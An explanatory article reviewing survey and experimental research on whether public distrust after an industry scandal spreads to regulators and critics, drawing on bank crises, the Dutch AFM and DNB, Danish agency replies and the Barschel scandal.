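# When public distrust of an industry spreads to its regulators and critics

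## What it means for distrust to spread from an industry

When an industry harms people, the public usually trusts the companies involved less. It may also lose trust in the industry's regulators and critics. A regulator is a public body that sets or enforces the industry's rules, such as a food safety agency or a financial supervisor. A critic is a person or organisation outside the regulator that publicly warns of the industry's harms, including anyone who campaigns for stricter rules. AI safety advocates, who warn of severe harm from advanced AI and ask for limits on it, are critics in this sense, whether or not they have ties to an AI company.

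Distrust has spread from an industry to a regulator or critic when trust in that regulator or critic falls after the industry's failure, and falls by more than trust in institutions generally. A scandal can also leave regulators and critics more trusted than before. After a bank collapses, some people will conclude that the supervisor failed to do its job, and others that the country needs a supervisor more than ever. Someone who had warned about the bank for years may look prescient or like one more financial insider.

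### Trust and distrust

Trusting an organization means being willing to rely on it because it seems able, well-meaning and honest. These three criteria come from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, and researchers who study regulators still base questionnaires on them. In *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2024), Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues asked citizens whether an agency performs its tasks competently, takes the public interest into account and acts honestly. A person could rate an agency differently on each, and might, for example, think a food inspectorate is honest but incompetent.

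Distrust is the expectation that a body will act against one's interests. This is more than a low level of trust. For example, someone who has never heard of the data protection authority neither trusts nor distrusts it.

Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, tested whether distrust is simply the opposite of trust. They used answers from 752 people in eight European countries and Israel who deal with regulators professionally, including legislators, officials, compliance managers and interest group representatives. On scales from 0 to 10, respondents rated how much they trusted the agency in their sector and how watchful their own organisation should be in case the agency's actions harmed it. The researchers used watchfulness as a measure of distrust because people who must deal with an agency cannot show distrust by avoiding it.

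The correlation between trust and watchfulness, the measure of distrust, was −0.187 after controls for country, type of respondent and personal characteristics, so trust accounted for only about 3% of the variation in watchfulness. The correlation should be close to −1 if distrust were just the bottom end of trust, and still moderate to strong if the two were opposites with neutral ground between them. Many respondents gave the same agency high scores on both. Ability, benevolence (the researchers' term for good intentions) and integrity each correlated with trust at between 0.42 and 0.58, but with watchfulness at only about −0.10.

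The watchfulness question is imprecise, however. A compliance manager may think the financial supervisor competent, fair and honest, and still watch it closely because it can fine his bank. That looks more like prudence than distrust, but the question's wording doesn't exclude it. Verhoest and colleagues also allow that people may trust an agency on one task and distrust it on another, in which case a narrower question might again show that people with high trust scores have low distrust scores. The respondents were also professionals, so the result may not apply to the public. Still, it is a good reason not to treat every low trust score as distrust, which existing surveys often do.

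The distinction matters because distrust seems harder to undo. Earlier research reviewed by Verhoest and colleagues finds that trust builds gradually, while a single act can set off distrust, and that distrust spreads from one domain to others more often than trust does. People also tend to avoid those they distrust and doubt what they say, so they have few chances to find out they were wrong. Critics depend almost entirely on people's willingness to listen, whereas regulators can still issue fines when people distrust them.

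### Four outcomes

After an industry's failure, a regulator or critic can lose, keep or gain trust, measured against the general trend in trust in institutions. If every institution's score drops by six points in a year, a regulator whose score also drops by six has kept its trust, and one whose score holds steady has gained some. A critic might gain trust because its warning proved correct, and a regulator because it acted early or because people want protection from companies they no longer believe.

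A fourth possibility for a regulator is that trust in it falls while demand for regulation (support for stricter rules) rises. Someone who thinks the agency failed to control the banks can want tougher banking law for that reason, perhaps with a different agency to enforce it. So a poll on whether the government should regulate an industry more strictly is a poor measure of whether people trust the body that would do the regulating.

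In ordinary times, support for regulation and trust in regulators seem to go together. Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp (2022), in *Effects of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles on citizen trust*, analysed the citizens' answers from the same six-country survey and found that people who favour stronger regulation tend to trust regulators more. But this analysis compares different people at one moment, so it doesn't show how a given person's views change after a scandal, when support for the rules and trust in the agency could diverge.

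### Why distrust might spread

There are at least four routes, and several may be open in the same scandal.

Guilt by association occurs when an organisation loses trust because people group it with a wrongdoer, whatever it did itself. Experimenters call this worse judgement the assimilation effect. An organisation may also look better next to a wrongdoer, which they call the contrast effect. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that trust in a sector may spill over to its regulator, although they started from the reverse idea, that confidence in the regulator supports confidence in the sector.

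Regulators and critics can also lose trust because of their own conduct. A regulator may have missed the harm, or noticed it and excused it, and a critic may have vouched for a company that later failed. The loss of trust may then be deserved. Regulators are particularly at risk because people often treat a scandal as a regulatory failure and seldom see the harm that an agency prevented.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Perceived capture is the public's belief that this has happened, whether or not it has. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues expected people to see a regulator as captured, and trust it less, if it heard the company's side before making a decision, but they found very little support for this in their experiment.

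Finally, people may suspect the speaker's motives. A critic might want donations, attention or to hurt a competitor, and a regulator might want a bigger budget. A warning from either could then fail to persuade people even if it is true and well argued.

There is little direct evidence on motives at this general level. The closest comes from the survey of professionals reported in the white paper *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance* (Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino, 2023). In all three sectors surveyed (finance, food safety and data protection), respondents rated agencies lower on benevolence than on ability or integrity. The white paper suggests this may be why respondents stay watchful. But they were judging whether the agency considered the interests of organisations like their own, so a bank's low rating of its supervisor on this measure gives the public little reason to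 worry.

In theory, the three parts of trust could help distinguish the routes. Blame for a missed harm should first lower ratings of ability, while perceived capture and suspicion of motives should lower ratings of benevolence, or good intentions. There is a hint of this in Aleksovska and colleagues' citizen data. Benevolence was the finance regulator's lowest score in five of the six countries and the finance companies' lowest score in all six. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if people thought the regulator had adopted the banks' priorities.

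It is a weak clue, however, because citizens' answers to the three questions about a regulator were closely correlated. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of related questions, ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect consistency. Most people seem to have one overall opinion of an agency and to base all three answers on it.

### The rival explanation

If people are losing trust in everything, distrust need not have spread by any of these routes. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* reports that trust fell between 2024 and 2025 in global companies, national companies, national governments, science and academia, NGOs and the United Nations. The polling firm asked people in 16 countries how much they trusted each to operate in the best interest of society, which is mainly a question about good intentions. It also presents "net trust", or trust minus distrust, but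 the possible answers ran from a lot of trust to no trust at all, so "distrust" can only mean little or no trust.

None of the bodies on that list is a regulator. But anyone who saw a regulator's score fall over the same year and knew of a scandal in its industry could easily blame the scandal for a drop that would have happened anyway.

It is less clear whether regulators share in the general decline in trust. Maggetti and colleagues argue that it affects them only weakly, possibly because agencies keep some distance from day-to-day politics and rely on expertise, though they call this explanation speculative. The evidence on citizens comes from a single survey in 2021, in which people rated the agencies fairly highly, so it cannot show whether trust was falling.

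Comparing people with each other can also mislead. Aleksovska and colleagues found that people who trust others in general also place more trust in regulators and regulated companies. So a poll in which the people who distrust banks also distrust the banking supervisor is not by itself evidence of spread, because those respondents may just be wary people. To detect spread, researchers need an experiment or measurements from before and after the failure, such as those a Dutch trust survey can supply for the 2008 financial crisis.

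### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose pollsters measure trust in an industry, its regulator and a public agency unrelated to the industry, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a scandal.

| | Before | After | Fall | Fall beyond the general 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 50 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| Its regulator | 60 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Unrelated agency | 62 | 56 | 6 | 0 |

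The regulator lost 12 points and the industry lost 20, so the regulator's raw loss was 60% of the industry's. But the unrelated agency also lost 6 points, which is a guess at how far the other two would have fallen without the scandal. Subtracting 6 points from each leaves a loss of 14 for the industry and 6 for the regulator, so the regulator's adjusted loss was about 43% of the industry's (6 divided by 14).

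The figure depends on that guess. If the pollsters had used parliament as the comparison, and trust in parliament had fallen by 10 points, the industry's net loss would be 10 points and the regulator's 2, and the figure would drop from 43% to 20%. If trust in regulatory agencies moves differently from trust in elected politicians, another agency is the better comparison. But that comparison can understate the spread, because the scandal may have reduced trust in the unrelated agency too. If the scandal caused 2 of that agency's 6 points of decline, the general fall was only 4 points, the industry's net loss was 16 and the regulator's 8, and the figure rises to 50%.

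Subtracting the general fall in trust still leaves different reasons mixed together in the regulator's 6 points. Some respondents may have marked the regulator down because they lump it together with the industry, which is guilt by association. Others may have blamed it for its own part, because its inspectors missed the harm. A blameless agency might try to make its separateness from the industry clearer, whereas an agency that missed the harm has something to fix.

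Separating the effect of association with the industry from the effect of a regulator's own conduct would require a body that shares the association but not the fault. A second regulator of the same industry, with no power over the practice that did the damage, might serve. If it lost 2 points of trust beyond the general fall, one could tentatively attribute 2 of the first regulator's 6 points to association and the other 4 to its own conduct, real or perceived. This relies on the strong assumptions that the public associates both regulators equally with the industry and knows which of them had which job.

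Averages can hide gains as well. If half the respondents raised their net score for the regulator by 4 points and the other half cut theirs by 16, the average would fall by 6 points. A pollster who looked only at that average would miss that the scandal had increased some respondents' trust in the regulator.

### Where trust in regulators usually starts

How far trust in a regulator can fall depends on where it starts. In June and July 2021, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues surveyed 5,765 citizens in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway, who rated their trust in national regulators of food safety, finance and data protection from 1 to 7. In most countries trust was slightly above the midpoint of 4. It was highest in the Netherlands and Norway and lowest in Israel. The invented regulator's 60 out of 100 would be 4.6 on this scale, so it is a fairly ordinary starting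 point.

Aleksovska and colleagues report the averages for each question. Averages for regulators ranged from 3.99 (Israelis on the finance regulator's concern for the public interest) to 5.41 (Norwegians on the data protection regulator's honesty). Averages for the companies and other organisations they regulate ranged from 3.32 to 5.24.

People can rate a regulator well above the industry it oversees, or about the same. Averaged over the three questions, Danes rated their finance regulator at about 4.6 and finance companies at about 3.5. Belgians rated their data protection regulator and the organisations it oversees almost equally, at a little over 4.8 each.

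These figures measure trust just after respondents had read a mild, fictional case of negligence by an organisation that the regulator oversees, so they are not a baseline. In the three cases, a vegetable grower used too much of a toxic pesticide, a bank failed to catch money laundering, and a hospital left patients' health data on an unsecured server. Most respondents then read how the regulator had reacted. The stories may have lowered the scores of companies more than those of regulators, which would exaggerate the gap. Because every respondent read such a story before answering, the answers cannot show how much the stories changed anyone's trust.

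## Experiments on scandals, regulators and critics

To measure how much a scandal changes trust, researchers need a comparison group that answers the same questions without reading or thinking about the scandal. In one simple design, they remind half the participants of a real scandal and compare their answers with those of the other half.

### Grouping with the wrongdoer, or comparing against him

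*Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (Bless and Schwarz, 1991) used this design in West Germany after the Barschel scandal, which it likens to Watergate. The politicians behind the scandal were all Christian Democrats and its victims were Social Democrats, so the participants were 32 University of Mannheim students who had reported no party preference. Half of them wrote down the names of politicians involved in the scandal first. The other half did so last, when it could no longer affect their ratings.

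The students then rated the trustworthiness of West German politicians in general, and of three well-known politicians who had no part in the scandal, on a scale from 1 to 11. Some rated politicians in general first, and others started with the three individuals. Each group had eight students.

| Whom the students rated | Not reminded of the scandal | Reminded of the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in general, rated first | 5.0 | 3.4 |
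| Three named politicians, rated first | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Politicians in general, rated second | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Three named politicians, rated second | 4.0 | 3.5 |

In their first ratings, students who had just thought about the scandal trusted politicians in general less (an assimilation effect) but trusted the three named politicians more (a contrast effect).

Bless and Schwarz explain both results with their inclusion/exclusion model. To judge how trustworthy a person or group is, we need an idea of them and a standard to compare them with, and we form both on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If the wrongdoers come to mind as part of the group we are judging, they lower our opinion of it. If they come to mind but aren't part of what we are judging, they become part of the standard, and almost anyone looks good next to them. The category "politicians in general" is wide enough to include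 the scandal's culprits, but a single named politician is a category of one, so the culprits can only serve as a comparison.

The model also requires the wrongdoers to be worse than the examples people would have thought of anyway, since otherwise remembering them changes nothing. And people must think of them in connection with the quality they are judging. Asking the students for Uwe Barschel's date of birth would have brought him to mind, but the researchers doubt it would have made other politicians look more trustworthy.

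The lower half of the table shows why pollsters should be careful about question order. Students seem to have based their second rating on their first. Those who had received the reminder and just given the three named politicians high marks rated politicians in general at 5.5, compared with 4.1 among students who had no reminder. The same reminder therefore lowered trust in politicians in general by 1.6 points when that question came first and raised it by 1.4 points when it came second. A survey that asks about banks, then the banking supervisor, then "the financial system" could produce a similar artefact.

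These numbers deserve little weight. The contrast effect in the first ratings missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p was just under 0.08). Among students who had no reminder, ratings differed by 0.9 points depending on the order of the questions, more than the contrast effect of 0.7. The published test results are also hard to reconcile with the averages. With equal groups and a shared estimate of error, a gap of 1.6 should produce an F value (the statistic behind the significance test) about five times as large as a gap of 0.7, but the reported values are 4.45 and 3.60. One of the figures may be a misprint.

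The pattern has held up in later work, though. Bless, Igou and colleagues found in *Reducing context effects by adding context information* that thinking of an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in other individual politicians. Both effects shrank when participants also had other relevant politicians in mind, so a notorious wrongdoer presumably affects trust most when he is the only example people can think of.

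Neither of these two studies asked people to rate a regulator, so what follows is a prediction from the model. A banking supervisor isn't a bank, so people might compare it with a failed bank and think better of it. They might also group the two together, as "the people who run finance", and think worse of it. The model doesn't predict which grouping people will choose, but it does suggest that being well known helps. Bless and Schwarz expect that a scandal would hurt politicians nobody has heard of, because people who know nothing about an individual fall back on their opinion of the group. Most of the public knows just as little about many regulators. If the same reasoning applies to agencies, an obscure one should suffer along with its industry, while a familiar one has a chance of gaining from the comparison.

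Being well known might not help a politician who resembles the culprits. One of the three named politicians had been through at least two scandals of his own, and the researchers thought students might group him with the culprits. But the reminder affected his ratings no differently from those of the other two. The researchers suggest that his scandals may have been too mild, but with eight students in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference.

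### Supporters and rivals

Unlike the Mannheim students, voters in a real election may have a party to defend. *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* (von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes, 2020) surveyed the same voters before and just after a major scandal broke late in a campaign. The scandal particularly damaged the candidate among his or her own supporters, and supporters who knew a lot about it also came to trust other politicians less. This runs counter to Bless and Schwarz's expectation that loyal supporters might treat a disgraced politician from their own party as an exception, which could even make the party look better by comparison.

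This spread did not depend on people turning against the candidate. That complicates the measure in the invented example above, which divided the regulator's loss of trust by the industry's. If people lower their opinion of everyone around the wrongdoer but not of the wrongdoer, the divisor is close to zero, and the ratio can become very large or meaningless even though the regulator's loss is modest. An industry's customers and admirers might react as a candidate's supporters do, but being loyal to a party is different from having an account at a bank.

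Research on brands is closer to industrial scandals. In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, Roehm and Tybout (2006) used three experiments to identify when one brand's scandal harms beliefs about competing brands and the product category. Spillover therefore affects some rivals and not others. Marketing researchers have since emphasised that the scandal has to come to mind and that the rival has to seem similar enough for people to draw conclusions about it from the scandal.

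Similarity explains only part of the results of a restaurant experiment described in Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants*. Participants learned of a food safety outbreak at one restaurant chain and said whether they intended to visit others. After an outbreak at a leading fast food brand such as McDonald's, they hesitated to visit a direct competitor such as Wendy's, but the outbreak made little difference to their willingness to visit lesser-known chains such as Hardee's. That fits the similarity account, but an outbreak at a lesser brand put people off both small and large competitors, including Outback Steakhouse, which isn't a fast food restaurant.

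People may take a failure at a minor chain as a sign of how restaurants in general handle food. Whatever the reason, a small or obscure firm can evidently do wide damage. The finding may not apply to regulators, since participants were deciding where to eat rather than whom to trust. A rival restaurant may also have the same kitchen practices as the one at fault, whereas a food inspectorate is connected to the outbreak because it was supposed to prevent it.

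### Bank scandals and support for regulation

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested how news of an industry's wrongdoing affects support for stricter rules. Their experiment was far larger than the Mannheim one. They surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. About 17,500 of them took part in a second wave, in which each read one of eight short mock news articles, or vignettes.

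The control article described the ordinary business of a non-bank company, such as Carrefour in France. Five articles described a real scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo in the United States or UBS in Switzerland. One gave only the facts of the scandal. Two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, and another told the story of a victim. The fifth blamed regulatory capture, describing how people move between senior jobs in government and banks. The remaining two articles covered banks without focusing on a scandal, and one of them was flattering.

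Participants then said how far they agreed with six statements. In substance these were:

- Bank executives who take excessive risks should go to jail.
- Government should regulate the size of bankers' bonuses.
- Government should regulate banks heavily even if that reduces credit.
- Government should stop big banks from using tax loopholes.
- Former government employees should not become executives at banks they used to regulate.
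- Regulators should have more power to punish banks that take advantage of consumers.

Three of these were worded the opposite way in the questionnaire, so the researchers reversed those answers. They combined all six into a score from 1 to 5, where a higher score means more support for regulation.

All five scandal articles raised the score. The plain scandal article and the one with left-wing comments raised it by 0.10, the victim's story by 0.11, the capture article by 0.12 and the article with right-wing comments by 0.13. These effects were small, at 13% to 17% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), and the differences between them were not statistically significant. For comparison, people who began the study one point less trusting of banks, on a scale from 1 to 9, scored about 0.16 higher on support for regulation. The flattering article about a bank made no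 significant difference.

When Culpepper and colleagues combined the scandal articles and analysed each country separately, the effect was significant in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The Swiss and British results were not significantly different from those of the other four countries, so they don't show that people there react differently.

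A second round of the experiment ran between August and October 2020, using only the capture article and a different scandal in each country. The overall effect was about half as large as in the first round, at 0.06. It was significant in Australia, France and the United Kingdom, but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. Only Switzerland had no significant effect of the capture article in either round. The researchers suggest that the Swiss have less latent hostility to banks for a scandal story to bring out. Average trust in big banks, on the same 1-to-9 scale, was 4.00 in Switzerland and between 2.91 and 3.58 in the other countries. The explanation is plausible, but low trust did not guarantee an effect. British trust was among the lowest, at 3.05, and the combined scandal articles had no significant effect there in the first round.

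If the Swiss explanation is right, a first scandal in an industry that people still like would increase demand for regulation less than a tenth scandal in an industry they already resent.

People can support regulation without trusting regulators. Readers of the capture article learned that officials and bankers had a cosy relationship, which is a reason to trust the regulator less, yet they wanted stricter rules about as much as readers of the other scandal articles did. Their trust in the regulator may also have fallen, but the scale has no question that measures it.

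One of the six statements, about officials taking jobs at the banks they regulated, could count distrust of regulators as support for regulation. People who think regulators can be bought have good reason to object to such moves, and objecting raises their score. In the first round, this statement had the weakest link to the overall score in five of the six countries, so some respondents may well have been expressing something other than a general wish for stricter banking rules. The result is good evidence that bank scandals slightly increase demand for regulation, at least for a few minutes. Surveys taken through the 2008 crisis are better evidence on trust in bank supervisors.

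### When the regulator is at fault

In June 2016 a Dutch regulator, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), gave researchers an unusual opportunity. It had been supervising a review in which banks were supposed to compensate small and medium-sized businesses that had bought interest rate derivatives, which are complex financial contracts. The banks made serious mistakes, and the AFM failed to check their work rigorously enough. An independent report was highly critical, and the AFM planned to announce the report's findings in a press release.

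For *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018) knew the publication date in advance, so they could survey people before and after it. Five days before publication, 819 members of a consumer panel rated the AFM's competence, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. Two days after publication, 564 of them rated it again, after being randomly assigned to read the press release, one of three real news articles, or nothing.

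Ratings of competence fell by about 0.5 points in each group that read a news article, by 0.26 in the press release group and by 0.22 in the group that read nothing. Ratings of benevolence and integrity did not fall significantly more in any group than in the group that read nothing. The drop in competence ratings in that group came mainly from people who had already seen the story on their own, whose ratings fell from 2.63 to 2.27. Ratings from those who hadn't seen it fell from 2.66 to 2.59.

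This supports the idea that blame for missing a harm should first reduce ratings of ability. It is also a counterexample to the six-country survey's finding that people seem to answer all three questions about an agency from one overall opinion. These panel members could think the AFM had done its job badly without thinking it dishonest or on the banks' side. They may have been better than most people at separating these judgments. The panel was 81% male with an average age of 61, and about half its members invested in the stock market, compared with fewer than one in five Dutch people. The AFM ran the panel for its own research and employed one of the study's three authors.

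The researchers conclude that the press release announced the error without reducing trust. The AFM had disclosed the error itself, apologised and described its plans to improve, and the design can't show which of these helped. The finding has limited practical use because many people hear of such failures only from the news. Journalists based their critical articles partly on the press release, and those articles did reduce trust in the AFM's competence.

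In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of replies with a representative sample of 1,568 Danish adults. Each participant read news stories about failures at two of three real agencies. The food safety and data protection stories again involved pesticide on vegetables and an unsecured hospital server, but this time people fell ill and hackers leaked the data. In the finance story, a bank's faulty IT system overcharged customers. The agency had been too lax in all three stories, but the finance story also had a version in which it had been too strict.

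In some stories the agency refused to comment. In others it admitted a problem, and either said it had acted within acceptable standards (a justification) or blamed a lack of resources (an excuse). In the rest it admitted responsibility, and either apologised or promised to prevent a repeat by assigning more staff. A control group read a story that mentioned no reply. Participants then rated their trust in the agency from 1 to 7.

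| Failure | No mention of a reply | Refused to comment | Admitted a problem | Admitted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety, too lax | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection, too lax | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance, too lax | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Finance, too strict | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.59 |

When the agency had been too lax, the justification and the promise of action were the most effective replies. The justification worked better than a refusal to comment in food safety and finance, and the promise worked better than a refusal in data protection and finance. The largest gap in the table between a refusal and a reply is 0.56 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations, in finance. When the finance regulator had been too strict, no reply made a significant difference.

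Admitting responsibility mattered less than the researchers had expected. It never did significantly better than admitting only that there was a problem, and it raised trust significantly above the control group's level only in data protection. Most of the benefit of replying therefore comes from not refusing to comment, which achieves less than repairing trust would.

The researchers had also expected people to be harsher on a lax regulator than on a strict one. In the finance control groups, average trust was 3.38 after the lax failure and 3.41 after the strict one. Random assignment makes it likely that both groups began with similar trust, so the two failures probably reduced trust in the regulator by about the same amount. With about 125 people in each group, the true difference could be roughly as large as a third of a point in either direction.

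The answers can't show how much trust participants lost, because every participant read about a failure and Aleksovska and colleagues chose not to measure trust beforehand, in case the first answers influenced the later ones. The six-country survey can't show this either.

In that survey, Danes who had read about a bank's negligence gave their finance regulator about 4.6 on a scale of the same length, 1.2 points higher than after the Danish stories about the regulator's own failure. We would expect a difference in this direction if people blame regulators more for their own failures than for their industry's misconduct. But the samples, years and stories all differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much more they blame them.

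Evidence from professionals also suggests that a regulator's own performance matters. Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues, in *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, ran an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six EU countries, including politicians, officials, and representatives of companies and interest groups. All read about a fictional energy regulator that an independent committee had criticised for its recruitment, procurement and decisions. The committee returned a few years later and found improvement in one version but none in the other.

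On an 11-point scale, average trust was 6.32 when the regulator had improved and 5.18 when it hadn't, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Whether the regulator was a national or an EU body made no significant difference. Improvement had about the same effect on respondents from regulated companies and business associations as on everyone else, although the business respondents trusted the regulator about half a point less overall.

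This effect is larger than that of any reply in Denmark, plausibly because an improvement confirmed by outsiders would count for more than an agency's own promise. The comparison is only suggestive, because the professionals knew much more about regulation than ordinary citizens do. The 1.14-point gap is the difference between fixing the problems and leaving them alone. It does not measure the effect of the failure itself, since both groups read about a regulator that had failed.

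This finding may apply less to industrial scandals because the committee criticized the regulator's decisions for applying rules too strictly, without considering the differences between companies. If the regulator had instead been too lenient and let companies harm the public, business respondents might have reacted differently from consumer groups.

### What follows for critics

None of these experiments included a critic. Their results suggest how people might treat one, especially one with ties to the industry, but each of these predictions needs its own test.

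According to the inclusion/exclusion model, readers will trust a former bank executive who now campaigns for stricter banking rules less after a banking scandal if they think of her as a banker. If they think of her as an individual with her own record, they may trust her more, because they now compare her with the disgraced bankers. Her reputation should therefore matter a good deal, since readers who have never heard of her may know only that she worked in banking.

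The same logic applies to critics. If one campaign organisation was found to have secretly taken money from banks, people might trust "campaigners" less but think better of a well-known campaigner who had refused such money. A poll about campaigners in general would not measure that gain.

It is less clear how much obvious self-interest would damage trust in a critic. A common intuition is that we believe people who speak against their own interests and discount those who speak for them. The AFM's press release fits the first half, since the agency published its own mistake and did no worse among people who read about it than among people who read nothing. By analogy, a critic with industry funding might do better to disclose it before a journalist does.

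But the Danish results don't fit the second half. The agency's claim that it had acted within acceptable standards was self-serving, yet it was one of the two most effective replies. The excuse was also self-serving, and it was no more effective than a refusal to comment. So people did not simply discount every self-serving statement. They may have cared more about whether a statement gave them a reason to think the agency had behaved properly.

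People might also distrust a critic as an industry insider and still agree with every rule she proposes. In the bank experiment, readers of the capture article had reason to think badly of regulators, but they still supported stricter regulation. For such a critic, the tie to the industry would make it harder to convince people of claims they can't check for themselves, such as a warning about a harm that hasn't happened yet.

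A direct test would give every participant the same warning but describe the speaker differently, perhaps as independent, as a former employee of the industry, or as someone whose organisation receives industry money. Half the participants would first read about a scandal in that industry. The researchers would ask separately whether participants trusted the speaker, believed the warning and wanted stricter rules. If the scandal reduced trust in the former employee but not in the independent speaker, that would be evidence of guilt by association, because both gave the same warning.

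### Time, repetition and familiar names

Even that experiment would measure only how people react within minutes of reading a few paragraphs. Culpepper and colleagues, Aleksovska and colleagues and Kappler and colleagues all measured opinions immediately after people read a vignette. The Dutch researchers waited two days after the real news broke, and could conclude only that its effect lasted at least several days. A regulator may regain the lost trust within a month, or the story may become the only thing people know about it.

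Scandals also come in series, and an experiment with a single story can't show whether the fifth does more damage than the first. The two rounds of the bank experiment don't test this either. Many people took part in both, and the effect was smaller the second time, but the second round used different banks and scandals and some reworded questions. The AFM's case may be closer to a real sequence. In December 2015, six months before the first survey, the agency had already admitted that it had not supervised the review rigorously enough. Panel members rated its competence below the midpoint of the scale before the press release came out, so the study may have measured a second blow to an agency that had already lost trust.

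Participants in a vignette experiment usually know only what the researchers tell them about the speaker. Many real critics have been on television for years, and the public already has an opinion of their character and motives. A scandal would have to change that opinion rather than create one. Aleksovska and colleagues suggest that the stories they used could affect trust in regulators partly because most citizens have only sketchy beliefs about regulators. If that is right, experiments with an unknown critic will tend to exaggerate how much one scandal, or one disclosed payment, would change the public's view of a well-known critic.

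## Surveys through the 2008 financial crisis

Several surveys were already running when banks began to fail in 2008, so they can show how trust changed over years rather than minutes or days. They measured trust in banks, supervisors and central banks, but not in the people who had warned of a crash.

### Who had which job before 2008

A bank supervisor checks that banks can absorb losses and repay their depositors. A central bank sets interest rates, mainly to control inflation, and lends to banks that run short of cash. In some countries one institution does both.

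In the Netherlands, the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), also supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. When the Dutch government bailed out large banks in 2008, people could reasonably ask what DNB had missed. The AFM, the regulator in the interest rate derivatives affair, deals with how financial firms treat their customers.

The European Central Bank (ECB) set interest rates for the euro area but did not supervise banks. National authorities did that until November 2014, when the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks. The ECB therefore had little to do with any earlier failure to inspect banks properly, although people could still blame it for keeping interest rates low while banks lent recklessly.

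The US Federal Reserve set interest rates and supervised many banks and the companies that owned them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the trading of shares and bonds and, from 2004, oversaw the largest investment banks, including Lehman Brothers. Both agencies were partly responsible for the failure.

### Trust in the Dutch supervisor

DNB runs an annual survey of public trust in the financial sector. Van der Cruijsen, de Haan and Roerink (2021) analysed the responses from 2006 to 2019, an average of 1,710 a year, in *Financial knowledge and trust in financial institutions*. Two of the three researchers worked at DNB, and trust in DNB was among the things they studied.

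Respondents rated their trust in DNB from 1 (absolutely no trust) to 4 (a lot of trust). Trust fell sharply during the crisis and had not fully recovered by 2019, when it averaged 2.8, a little above the middle of the scale. That year, trust in the financial sector averaged 2.4 on a scale with the same endpoints, so respondents trusted the supervisor more than the firms it supervised.

These figures don't settle whether distrust spread from the banks to DNB, because the researchers did not compare DNB with an unrelated public agency.

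The state of the economy may also have mattered. When unemployment in the previous year was one percentage point higher, the odds that a respondent gave a higher rating were about 24% lower for DNB and about 10% lower for banks. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The difference between DNB and banks may come partly from the wording, since the question about banks was whether they could always repay deposits, while the question about DNB was more general.

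With only 14 years of unemployment figures, however, anything else that worsened and then improved over the same period could produce a similar result. The economy is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because trust in DNB had still not recovered by 2019, when Dutch unemployment was about as low as before the crisis.

If people blame the supervisor when their own bank gets into trouble, customers of the failed banks should have lost the most trust in DNB. In the year after a government bailout, customers of the rescued bank had 14% lower odds than other respondents of giving DNB a higher rating. Their odds of giving banks in general a higher rating were 30% to 39% lower, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. So the bailout seems to have damaged trust in the banks more than trust in their supervisor.

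Even the modest effect on DNB is uncertain. The researchers counted bailouts only in 2009 and 2013 and did not adjust for each year separately, so the 14% may partly reflect lower trust in DNB among other people in those years. An earlier study by van der Cruijsen, de Haan and a colleague found that personal experience of the crisis had no significant direct effect on trust in the supervisor.

Customers of two banks that went bankrupt, Icesave and DSB, did not trust DNB significantly less than others did. This is surprising, because a bankruptcy is more frightening for savers than a bailout. But the estimate is imprecise, and Icesave belonged to an Icelandic bank supervised mainly by Iceland's authorities.

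If trust in DNB fell sharply and personal experience explains little of the fall, most people who lost trust must have done so for reasons that also affected people whose own bank was safe, such as the news or the recession. A scandal in another industry can therefore reduce trust in its regulator well beyond the people the scandal harms.

The survey also supports the earlier finding that failure damages perceived ability more than perceived honesty, although this question was about managers of financial institutions. After the government nationalised the bank and insurance group SNS Reaal in 2013, its banks' customers had 56% lower odds of giving managers a higher rating for competence, but only 24% lower odds for integrity. The difference in integrity ratings was borderline statistically significant.

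People rated the institutions they used themselves higher than the same kind of institution in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave their own bank an average of 4.0 and banks in general 3.7. They gave their own pension fund 3.7 and pension funds in general 3.4. This resembles the Mannheim results for named politicians and politicians in general. But people usually choose their own bank, which gives them another reason to rate it highly. A pollster who asks about "financial regulators" might likewise get lower ratings than one who asks about DNB by name.

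### Which way distrust travels

People who trust DNB also tend to trust banks, insurers and pension funds. Compared with people who had absolutely no trust in DNB, those with a lot of trust were 19 percentage points more likely to give one of the two most trusting answers about whether banks would repay deposits, which were that they predominantly trusted banks to do so (9 points) or trusted them completely (10 points).

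We would expect this pattern whether distrust spreads from banks to their supervisor or from the supervisor to banks. Van der Cruijsen and colleagues started from the second idea. People who believe the supervisor keeps banks safe have a reason to believe their savings are safe.

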